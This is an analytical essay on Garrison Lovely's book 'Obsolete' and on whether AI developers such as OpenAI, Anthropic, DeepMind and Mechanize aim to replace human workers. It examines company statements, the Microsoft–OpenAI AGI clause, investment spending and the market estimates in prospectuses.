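# The goal of replacing human labour with general-purpose AI, and the claim that it is the AI industry's central aim

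## The claim that the AI industry aims to make human workers unnecessary

Several of the largest AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. Garrison Lovely argues in *Obsolete* (2026) that this goal is a machine that does people's jobs in their place, and that the industry's central aim is therefore to make human workers unnecessary. The claim combines a statement about what the companies intend with a prediction about what would happen to everyone else if they succeeded, and the evidence for their intentions is quite different from the evidence for the prediction.

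Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who has written cover stories for *The Nation* and *Jacobin*, two left-wing American magazines, and runs a newsletter on the economics and geopolitics of AI, also called *Obsolete*. The book went on general sale on 15 September 2026 with the subtitle *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*. In its opening pages, Lovely accuses a tiny group of people, backed by the world's richest organisations, of "attempting to render humanity obsolete". He calls their combined effort the Obsoleting Project, which includes the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suppliers such as the chip maker Nvidia.

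Lovely uses "obsolete" in an economic sense. A person is obsolete when no employer has a reason to pay for their work, even if they are valuable in other ways.

### Labour, capital and earlier machines

In economics, labour is the work people do, mostly for a wage, and capital is the things owners provide for that work, such as buildings, tools, vehicles, computers and software. A bakery owner who wants to sell more bread can hire another baker or buy a second oven. The owner usually does some of each, because an oven needs someone to load it and too many bakers sharing one oven get in each other's way.

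Automation means using a machine for a task that a person used to do. Most jobs consist of several tasks, so automating one of them can hurt or help the worker. Economists speak of replacement, or substitution, when a machine takes over so many of the tasks that the employer no longer needs the worker, and of augmentation when the worker stays and gets more done with the machine's help.

Replacement and augmentation can be hard to tell apart in practice. Christopher Webb's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), opens with the example of a friend who works as a software engineer. When a hard problem comes up, colleagues now ask why the friend doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which usually produces an impressive solution within minutes. This fits the textbook definition of augmentation, since the friend still has the job and the team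 gets more done. But the friend has lost the standing that came with solving hard problems and feels more or less interchangeable.

Owners have been substituting capital for labour for centuries. Lovely gives the examples of tractors replacing scythes and looms replacing needles, but says the substitution only ever went "to a point". A tractor does the work of many people with scythes, yet it still needs a driver and a mechanic, and a second tractor is useless without a second driver. The supply of workers therefore limited how far capital could replace labour, and workers take years to raise and educate and need food and housing. Lovely thinks machine intelligence could remove that limit by letting owners buy labour the way they now buy equipment.

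### A machine that "produces labor itself"

This is why Lovely drops the term AGI. The phrase suggests an artificial brain that thinks as people do, which draws attention to what the machine would be, while he thinks the important question is what it would do. He also thinks people have abused the term so much that it is no longer useful. He replaces it with the Obsoleting Machine, a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than products or services.

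The history of the Turing test is a decent precedent for his complaint. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the host Patrick McKenzie recalls that the test was the universal standard of machine intelligence when he studied computer science in 2004. Lovely encountered it as the standard in a philosophy class around 2016. Language models now pass it, and the field has moved on because passing turned out to be a poor guide to which jobs a model could do.

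Lovely's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), an extract from the book's first chapter, gives the full definition of an Obsoleting Machine. Such a machine could join a team indefinitely, "execute the job end-to-end", and make ordinary employment unnecessary. People could still earn a living only where customers prefer a human or the law requires one.

This standard is deliberately demanding. Lovely compares the frontier models of early 2026 (then the most capable general-purpose models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) to consultants whom a firm can hire only once each. Each consultant can read the notes that earlier ones left, does a finite amount of work, and is then replaced by another. Lovely also stresses the difference between automating 99.9 per cent of a process and automating all of it. Self-driving cars and AI customer-service agents still need human help now and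 then, so somebody has to be on the payroll to provide it.

The definition of an Obsoleting Machine is so strict that a model handling nine-tenths of the work in an office would not meet it, though the office might still let most of its staff go. Much of what Lovely fears could therefore happen without anyone building such a machine. The definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, where AGI need only outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

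McKenzie raised a different doubt, telling Lovely it was not intuitively obvious that the machine makes labour. McKenzie instead described a machine where "we turn a crank and cognition comes out". Thinking is one ingredient of labour, and for a programmer or a copywriter it may be nearly the only one. But a nurse also has to lift patients, and an auditor has to be someone a court can hold to account. If AI supplies only cognition, cheap cognition could make the nurse's other skills more valuable. Such a machine would not meet Lovely's definition, which requires the whole job. McKenzie's wording leaves open whether the industry is building towards the whole job or only the part that happens on a screen.

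### The argument in steps

Lovely does not number his argument, but it breaks down into seven claims.

1. AI developers say that replacing human work is their goal.
2. Their finances push them towards it. Lovely calls the Project an "inequality engine" that would turn vast sums of capital into other people's unemployment for the benefit of shareholders.
3. They train their models for it, on the kinds of work that employers now pay people to do.
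4. If they succeeded, the economy would no longer need most workers. On the podcast Lovely said that output would go "to the moon" and wages would "crater", and then added that it wouldn't be quite that simple.
5. Past industrial change gives no assurance that workers would recover, because earlier machines always left something that only people could do.
6. Few people want this to happen.
7. People can stop it.

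These claims are fairly independent. A company can sincerely intend to build such a machine and fail. Developers might also care mainly about subscriptions or their share price and incidentally produce a replacement for labour, with the same effect on wages as if they had planned it. Company statements cannot settle what would happen to wages, which is a question for economists, or whether the Industrial Revolution is a fair guide, which is partly a question for historians.

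The step from the sixth claim to the seventh needs some explaining, because it is odd that the Project goes ahead if almost nobody wants it. Lovely's publisher gives three reasons on his behalf: people do not know it is happening, do not believe it will work, or do not think they can stop it. The third reason is hard to dismiss. Lovely holds that the Project is far larger than the Gilded Age monopolies, the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and the more one treats its size as a reason to expect success, the harder it looks to stop.

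Developers' plans also need customers, and Lovely argues that employers are keen. In Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), another extract from the book, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concludes from talking to many chief executives that "they'll automate [jobs] as fast as they possibly can". The extract also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than a thousand large employers, in which over 40 per cent planned to cut their workforce by 2030 because of automation. This is good evidence of what individual firms would like to do but weaker evidence about the total number of jobs, since work that one firm sheds can reappear at another, and the Forum itself headlined the same report with 78 million new job opportunities by 2030.

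According to Lovely, automation appeals to employers both because it makes labour cheaper and because it weakens the bargaining position of the workers who remain. An employer who could replace them has less reason to give in to their demands. If that is right, the prospect of an Obsoleting Machine could hold wages down well before anyone builds one.

### What the claim leaves open

Lovely states that the Obsoleting Machine does not yet exist. He says only that he does not rule out that one could be built, and he takes no position on what form the first one might take.

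The argument also doesn't depend on a date. He writes that whether the machine is possible within a few years or a few decades "matters far less than whether it's possible at all". That seems right for deciding whether anyone should be building it, but wrong for almost everything else. A fifty-year-old bookkeeper and a government planning its pension system, for example, would both care a great deal whether it arrived in 2030 or 2060.

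He also does not claim that everyone involved believes in the goal, and says that some participants in the Project do not think it is possible. Nvidia earns money on its chips whether or not the models that run on them ever replace human workers. "Project" is therefore a slightly awkward word, since it suggests a shared plan among fierce competitors and suppliers with their own motives. "Obsoleting" is more awkward, because anyone who agrees to call the industry's work the Obsoleting Project has already accepted the claim about its aim, which is the claim most in need of proof.

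Because Lovely's claim is about the industry's aims, technical setbacks cannot refute it. If today's training methods stop producing progress, he expects the industry to use its now considerable funds to look for another route. Evidence against the claim would have to concern the industry's purpose, such as developers passing up chances to replace workers or earning most of their revenue from products that keep workers in their jobs.

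### Forerunners

The worry that machines will replace human workers is much older than the AI industry. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Wiener argued that workers who compete with slave labour have to accept its terms, and expected unemployment far worse than in the depression of the 1930s. Wiener was thinking mostly of factories, but the argument applies to offices with little change.

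Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research at Stanford, proposed a goal very like the Obsoleting Machine two decades before Lovely accused the industry of pursuing it. In the 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson urged researchers to work towards this target by building general systems that could learn one job after another.

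Lovely goes back to Charles Babbage, the English inventor who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. He draws on an essay in the magazine Logic by the AI scholar Meredith Whittaker, who connects Babbage's calculating engines to methods of controlling workers that planters had first developed on enslaved people. On this reading, Babbage wanted to break work into standard, measurable pieces as a step towards automating all of it. But in the words Lovely quotes, Babbage recommends machinery only as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". An employer who uses machinery to discipline workers still employs them, so Babbage fits better into a history of workplace surveillance than into one of replacing workers.

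### Reception across the political spectrum

Lovely sorts the debate over AGI into three camps. Worriers think that AGI is possible and probably catastrophic. Accelerationists think that it is possible and want it soon. Critics, among them the linguist Emily Bender, doubt that it is possible and tend to treat talk of it as hype. Lovely counts himself in a fourth group, the reformers, who blame competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability for both AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes. The charge that the industry is trying to make human workers obsolete should appeal to both worriers and critics, since someone who expects the attempt to fail can still object to it.

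The book has found politically varied readers. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, ran an extract and a largely favourable review by Webb, which grants that the book's charge may at first sound "tendentious at best" but says the companies have been remarkably candid about their ambitions. The economist Daron Acemoglu and Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, endorsed the book, and *Publishers Weekly* called it "a disquieting debut". Because publishers choose which praise to print, the endorsements are better evidence of the range of Lovely's admirers than of the book's general reception. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank with a conservative reputation, took the opposite view before the book was published. It presented Lovely and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as prophets on opposite sides of a misleading contest between machines and humans,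 and argued that the uses people design for AI will decide what it comes to mean.

Perhaps the warmest praise came from Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist and an editor at large of *Compact*, a magazine that combines social conservatism with scepticism about markets, who called *Obsolete* "easily the most important book in the world right now". His own reasons, however, have more to do with vocation and human distinctiveness than with pay. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, published two months before the book's general release, Conti (2026) complained that opponents of AI had concentrated overwhelmingly on its economic effects. He argued that redistributing income or transferring control of the technology would do little about the harm it was already causing. Many of *Jacobin*'s readers would put those two remedies first.

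Conti also wrote that industry leaders had recently softened their language and disavowed the goal of making humans completely obsolete in the economy, while the major companies remained officially committed to building AGI.

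## What AI developers say they are building

Conti was right on both counts. OpenAI still defines its goal by comparison with human work, and in 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, began saying publicly that the company does not want to replace anybody. Whether this contradicts the goal depends on what kind of statement each one is.

An aim is something a company is trying to bring about, for its own sake or as a step towards something else. If a firm aimed to remove workers and its product left them all in their jobs, it would see the product as a failure and go back and fix it. A company expects to cause a foreseen side effect and carries on anyway, but would be just as happy without it. Developers also make forecasts, which can be of things they dread, and sales pitches to customers, investors or voters. A pitch can be sincere, and one sentence can be both a forecast and a pitch, so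 classifying their statements takes some judgement. The first step in Lovely's argument, that developers say replacing human work is their goal, depends on statements of aim.

### OpenAI's charter

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

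The definition requires a system to be autonomous, so software that needs an operator at every step does not qualify, however good it is. The system also has to outperform people at work somebody would pay for. But OpenAI wrote "most", which could leave out many occupations, and it wrote "work", not "jobs". Since a job is a bundle of tasks, a system could in principle do most of the economy's tasks better than people while most people kept jobs built around the remaining tasks. The charter does not mention wages or unemployment. Its economic promises concern who gets the benefits, and it commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

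OpenAI has also described the same mission without mentioning work. On a page headed *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This suggests that OpenAI uses paid work to make a vague idea of intelligence measurable. The implications for workers are similar under either description, since a system generally smarter than people would presumably outperform them at most office work.

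OpenAI has published newer statements without changing its charter. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019 (*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). In *Our principles* (26 April 2026), Altman set out five principles, including "empowerment" and "universal prosperity". He repeated the mission but did not define AGI or mention the charter. He predicted that people with easy access to AI would find new ways to create value, and wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone could take part.

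That last remark reads like an acknowledgement of a side effect, as does a policy paper that OpenAI's global affairs team released earlier that month. According to Fortune (2026), the paper described the economic effects the company expects from superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and suggested responses ranging from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. The proposal for a public wealth fund suggests that OpenAI expects its product to change the job market substantially.

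### AGI in the Microsoft agreements

For several years the term also had a legal use. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. Someone therefore had to be able to tell when that had happened. The charter's definition was not much help, because there is no agreed list of economically valuable work and no agreed test of whether AI outperforms people at most of it.

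The two companies' solution became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on their undisclosed 2023 agreement. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder, in *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, described the sum as an addition to a test much like the charter's, but with "commercially valuable" instead of "economically valuable". The threshold was a long way off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a profitable year until 2029.

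The clause doesn't prove that AGI was only ever about money, since Microsoft may have needed it as protection against a partner that could declare AGI early and cut off its access to the technology. The threshold is also a poor measure of how much labour a system replaces. A company might earn $100 billion from subscriptions and advertising without anyone losing their job. It might also build something very close to Lovely's Obsoleting Machine and earn much less, if rivals built one too and drove the price down. The clause is therefore weak evidence of what either company wanted to happen to workers, though it is good evidence of what they wanted from each other.

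In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. As late as 27 February 2026 the two companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

Two months later the clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April, the day after Altman's principles appeared. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft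 rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. As far as the published terms show, no payment between the two companies now depends on what AGI means, so OpenAI can use the term loosely or stop using it without affecting those payments.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, defines AGI without reference to pay. In a 2025 safety paper, its researchers described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. An earlier paper from the laboratory, *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, objected that OpenAI's wording misses abilities with no clear market price, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. It also argued that a definition should concern what a system can do and should not require real-world deployment, as a definition based on displaced labour would. By this account,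 a system that could do nearly everything would be AGI even if it had not displaced any workers.

DeepMind defines its aim as a capability, without reference to how employers would use it. Its definition separates the two more clearly than OpenAI's does, but the capability could still cover most of a bookkeeper's work, which consists almost entirely of cognitive tasks. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, as saying that AI that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away".

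### Amodei's "general labor substitute"

The phrase closest to Lovely's own comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI is becoming "a general labor substitute for humans". He used it in a chapter on economic dangers, though out of context it sounds like a product description. The chapter is headed "Player piano", which is also the title of Kurt Vonnegut's novel about a society whose machines have left most people without useful work.

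In the essay, the phrase is a warning based on a forecast. Amodei begins with farming, where machines first made parts of the job more efficient and then did most of it, while farmers did ten times as much of what was left. Eventually machines did nearly all of it, and people moved to factories. He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path, partly because it is moving faster than earlier technologies. It also covers such a wide range of mental abilities that it will be good at the new jobs that would normally absorb displaced workers, which is the point of the phrase. Finally, AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may affect people with lower intellectual ability in every trade at once, and retraining does little about that.

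The fourth reason is that gaps in what AI can do close quickly. When a machine takes over most of a job, the part it can't do usually keeps people employed. In Amodei's example, a machine makes widgets but somebody still has to load the raw material, and even if loading takes 1 per cent of the old effort, workers can make a hundred times as many widgets. With AI, he writes, developers measure what each model does badly, collect tasks that capture the weakness, and train the next model on them. This reason is harder to classify than the others because it describes what Anthropic and its rivals choose to do at every release, though Amodei presents it as a fact about the technology. His forecast is therefore partly a prediction about his own company's conduct.

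Amodei does not present mass unemployment as something Anthropic wants. He recommends progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. He distinguishes customers who use AI for "cost savings", doing the same with fewer people, from those who use it for "innovation", doing more with the same people, and hopes to steer companies towards the latter. But he adds that any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both, and that stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". Mass unemployment is therefore a clear case of a foreseen side effect, since he expects and dislikes the harm and proposes ways to soften it, but continues to develop the technology.

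People who do not share his belief that AI is inevitable, and think society can choose whether to build it, may hear a threat when he predicts that it will take their jobs. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this point in May 2026, in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. Smith's distinction between a prediction and a threat is a good one, and it depends on whether Anthropic could in fact do otherwise.

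Amodei made his best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He said he was speaking up because the technology's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest" (Fortune, 2025). In the 2026 essay he complained that some people had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present.

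A year after the Axios interview, he sounded milder. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that when AI takes over nine-tenths of a job, the remaining tenth expands to fill the worker's time and productivity rises about tenfold. The Decoder took this as a retreat in *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*, but it seems to be only part of his January argument. In that essay's farming story, the tenfold expansion comes before a stage at which machines do almost everything. Fortune noted that he immediately qualified his optimistic account by saying that AI is moving faster than past technologies.

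Amodei's colleagues also differ in tone. Later that month Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In July Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database for which Claude could do every task. Fortune presented this as undercutting Amodei, which it partly does, but McCrory's one-year forecast cannot refute Amodei's, which runs for up to five years.

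### Mechanize, which wants all of it

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that does not train its own models, has made the plainest statement of the aim. Its three founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit group that studies trends in AI. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised products that would enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by the world's total wages, and said they wanted to realise the resulting abundance as soon as possible. Martin Ford's *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, an extract from the 2026 edition of his *Rise of the Robots*, quotes Besiroglu's wish to get there "as fast as possible".

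Mechanize sells simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories. A model practises a task there, such as debugging an application, and receives a grade that guides its training. The company currently focuses on software engineering, but in the long run it wants to make it possible to automate "all valuable work in the economy".

Full automation is clearly an aim of Mechanize, which would have failed by its own account if people were still doing most of the world's paid work in fifty years. The founders want it as a means to higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine, but they are still trying to bring it about. The reaction was hostile. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Besiroglu "a traitor" in a post that Fortune quoted.

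It is less clear how much this proves about the rest of the industry. A laboratory can buy a simulated software office because it wants a model that writes good software, without caring whether the supplier wants an economy without workers. The purchases still bring that economy somewhat closer. Shared ownership would be stronger evidence of a shared aim. Ford names Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as an investor, which would tie Mechanize directly to a frontier developer, but Dean is not on the list of investors that Mechanize publishes. That list does include Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

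The founders also disagree with Amodei about which uses of AI will make the most money. He often describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", while they are betting that most of the value will come from automating ordinary labour. If they are right, even a developer that set out to build genius-level AI would have a strong commercial reason to sell AI that does ordinary jobs.

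### Musk, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI models and humanoid robots, talks about the end of necessary work more happily than Amodei does. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, and compared a future job to growing vegetables in the garden when the shop sells them. He had made much the same prediction to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in 2023. The forum remark was a forecast, but it was also a pitch to investors from someone with robots to sell. It comes closer to a statement of aim than anything from Altman or Amodei, since Musk is building the machines and seems to like the result. He did not say what people would live on, which worries Lovely most.

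In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta accused others in the industry of wanting to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity living on a dole. Meta, he wrote, would instead put superintelligence in individuals' hands to help them pursue their own goals. He expected people to spend less time in office software and more time creating things and connecting with each other. The letter is partly a pitch, and it suits a company that earns most of its money from advertising and has much less to sell to employers than its rivals do. It also shows that a well-informed competitor saw the rest of the industry as Lovely did, although Zuckerberg had an interest in making his rivals look bad.

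In November 2025, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, offered another alternative, which he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant very capable systems that stay within set limits and serve people, and gave medical diagnosis as one of his main examples. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within twelve to eighteen months AI would be able to automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a computer. The two views are compatible because his concern is mostly with control, and an AI that humans fully control can still do an accountant's job.

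### Altman's change of message

Altman has been writing about AI and jobs for more than a decade, and at first he expected AI to eliminate a great many of them. In 2014, as Smith recounts, he warned of "a new idle class" and explored a universal basic income as a response. He opened his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) by predicting that software would do more and more of the work people now do. He expected power to shift from labour to capital, leaving most people worse off unless policy changed, and he proposed taxing companies and land and sharing the proceeds. Nothing in these forecasts suggests that he wanted an idle class.

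By the mid-2020s Altman was stressing that people would adapt. In *Three Observations* (February 2025) he wrote that they would find "new ways to be useful to each other", though these might not look much like today's jobs. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) he still listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts, but added that the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies once out of reach.

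In early May 2026 Altman went further in a post on X. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he wrote that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not "entities to replace them", and that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long run. He also wrote that people who did not want to work hard would not have to, and could still have an "amazing life of prosperity". This fits a little awkwardly with his other statements, because if people can live that well without working hard, most of them presumably get their income from something other than wages. That view is close to Musk's comparison of future work to growing vegetables in a garden.

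At the end of the month, Altman told a bank's conference in Sydney that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how fast AI would remove entry-level office jobs, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions* (2026). He also wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed.

In May, Altman used the X post to deny an aim and his Sydney remarks to withdraw a forecast about the next few years. His long-run view changed little, as Smith points out, because Altman had been predicting new kinds of work since at least 2024. What shifted was mostly his emphasis and near-term expectations. He did not withdraw the charter's definition of AGI, and OpenAI did not replace it.

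Smith suggests several motives for the new tone. Polls showed Americans turning strongly against AI, politicians in both parties were considering tighter control of the industry, including nationalisation, and OpenAI had a chance to present itself as the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic. These motives are plausible and make the X post look like a sales pitch. But Smith observes that the older promises to replace people also appealed to corporate customers and investors who hoped to eliminate labour costs, so a reader who discounts the 2026 remarks as public relations should probably discount some of the earlier predictions too. Smith welcomes the new pitch, even from people who don't believe it yet, because researchers who think of AI as a tool for humans may start to build it that way.

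OpenAI's fullest denial came on 8 June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called it unfulfilling and dangerous. The statement carries more weight than a post on X because Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. But it is quite narrow, since a company could automate nine-tenths of paid work without contradicting it. They also wrote that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing", but a business needs far fewer people to make those decisions than to carry them out.

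The same document lists the company's three main goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. AI research is the only occupation they single out for automation. They say automating it is necessary for making AI safe, because alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is too hard for humans to solve quickly without AI's help.

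### When human work is the yardstick

None of this settles how to interpret a company that measures its success against human work but says it does not want to end that work. James Watt used a similar measure. He rated his steam engines in horsepower because many of his potential customers used horses, so they could see how many horses an engine could replace. The unit was a sales device. Horses eventually disappeared from industry, but nobody had set out to remove them.

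OpenAI states openly and in writing that it intends to build AI capable of replacing human labour. Workers are replaced, however, only if employers buy the system and then decide to lay people off. OpenAI can therefore work hard on the technology while denying, perhaps honestly, that it wants to replace workers. If it built AGI and everybody stayed in a good job, the company would still have every reason to declare its mission fulfilled. By that test, job losses are a side effect of OpenAI's plans rather than their goal, and the same is true of Anthropic's.

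But Watt could not have known what would happen to horses, whereas today's developers have made detailed predictions about workers. They also sell to employers, many of whom are keen to cut staff. A company that goes ahead knowing this is responsible for more than its stated purpose. Lovely's first step holds in a weaker form. Only Mechanize, and perhaps Musk, treats replacement itself as the goal, but the leading developers say they are building machines able to replace most workers, which may be just as bad for a bookkeeper.

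Whether job loss is a developer's aim or a side effect matters for what happens next. A developer for whom it is a side effect could accept a tax, a rule or a change of product that kept more people in work, and still get what it says it wants. Mechanize could not do that without giving up its purpose. The distinction also gives a way to check the denials, because sooner or later a developer will have to choose between a profitable product that removes workers and a less profitable one that keeps them. Amodei at least describes the choice, and wrote that Anthropic was "actively thinking about" how to steer customers. Altman's principles and the June plan contain several promises about sharing the gains from AI, but none to hold back a product because it would put people out of work.

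## Why investors' returns may depend on wages

A developer's freedom to hold back a product that replaces workers depends partly on how much money it has to earn. Lovely's second claim is that the companies' finances push them towards replacing people. The usual argument for this is that ordinary software sales look too small to repay what technology companies are spending on data centres (the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models), while the wages employers pay each year look more than large enough.

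### What the companies have promised to spend

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg's count. Alphabet had committed the most, over $1 trillion (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's findings, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Alphabet's total had grown nearly eightfold in a year. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, and it will pay for some of them over 30 years.

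The $3 trillion is a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes about $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, some of which have little to do with data centres, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and the content licences that Alphabet and Amazon buy. Bloomberg also left out existing leases and debts, which lowers the total. All of this is promised future spending. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July how much the companies had already spent, and expected 2026 alone to add $745 billion.

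Free cash flow, the money a business has left after covering its running costs and buying new equipment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, even though both are very profitable. Oracle's turned negative earlier. Oracle expects it to be positive again by 2028, and until then plans to borrow from suppliers and have customers pay in advance. Companies in this position need a lot of new revenue.

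### The size of the wage bill

Ford quotes the figures that Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, uses to describe its market. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin as saying that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. The world's wages are about forty times that amount.

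Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI research, told Bloomberg TV in the autumn of 2025 that, apart from charging fees for chatbots, the obvious way to make money from AI was to replace workers with something cheaper (Fortune, 2025). He thought the big companies were "betting on it causing massive job replacement" because that was where the big money was. Soon afterwards he told Senator Bernie Sanders that the industry was investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and that "one of the main sources" of the money to repay it would be AI that does people's work much more cheaply, according to a later report in Fortune (2025).

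Hinton inferred the companies' plans from the size of their bills. He called replacing workers one of the main sources of money, and mentioned chatbot fees as another. Ford also hedges, writing that the savings from automating jobs are "almost certainly" a major consideration for companies looking for a profitable business model.

### How SpaceX and Anthropic describe their markets

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, is better evidence of what companies tell investors. It often includes an estimate of the company's total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer.

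SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, SpaceX put its market at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for a single item, "enterprise applications", while rockets and satellite internet make up less than $2 trillion.

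The summary of the prospectus does not mention wages beside the $22.7 trillion figure. But that figure is about fifteen times Bajarin's figure for enterprise software, and SpaceX also left China out of its estimate, so it can't simply have added up existing software budgets. Payroll is the most likely employer expense on this scale, though this is an inference.

SpaceX, by contrast, describes AI "not as a substitute for human minds, but as an amplifier". But in the same passage it looks forward to rapid progress by "smaller, core teams of experts" and to businesses that achieve far more with "minimal scaling friction". A firm that uses AI to grow without hiring is using it for augmentation in the textbook sense, but the people it would otherwise have hired still miss out on those jobs.

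In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, the company reportedly started from all the work that AI models could complete, whereas a software company would normally start from an existing category such as cloud computing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* also describes Anthropic as "counting work". Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for a product like Claude's code-writing is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

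The Journal's report came two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, so it is evidence of what Anthropic planned to pitch. The prospectus mentions job displacement among the risks. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti complains that Anthropic lists such harms only as they might become a cost to the company. This is roughly what one would expect of a document written for shareholders, and it fits a company that regards lost jobs as a side effect.

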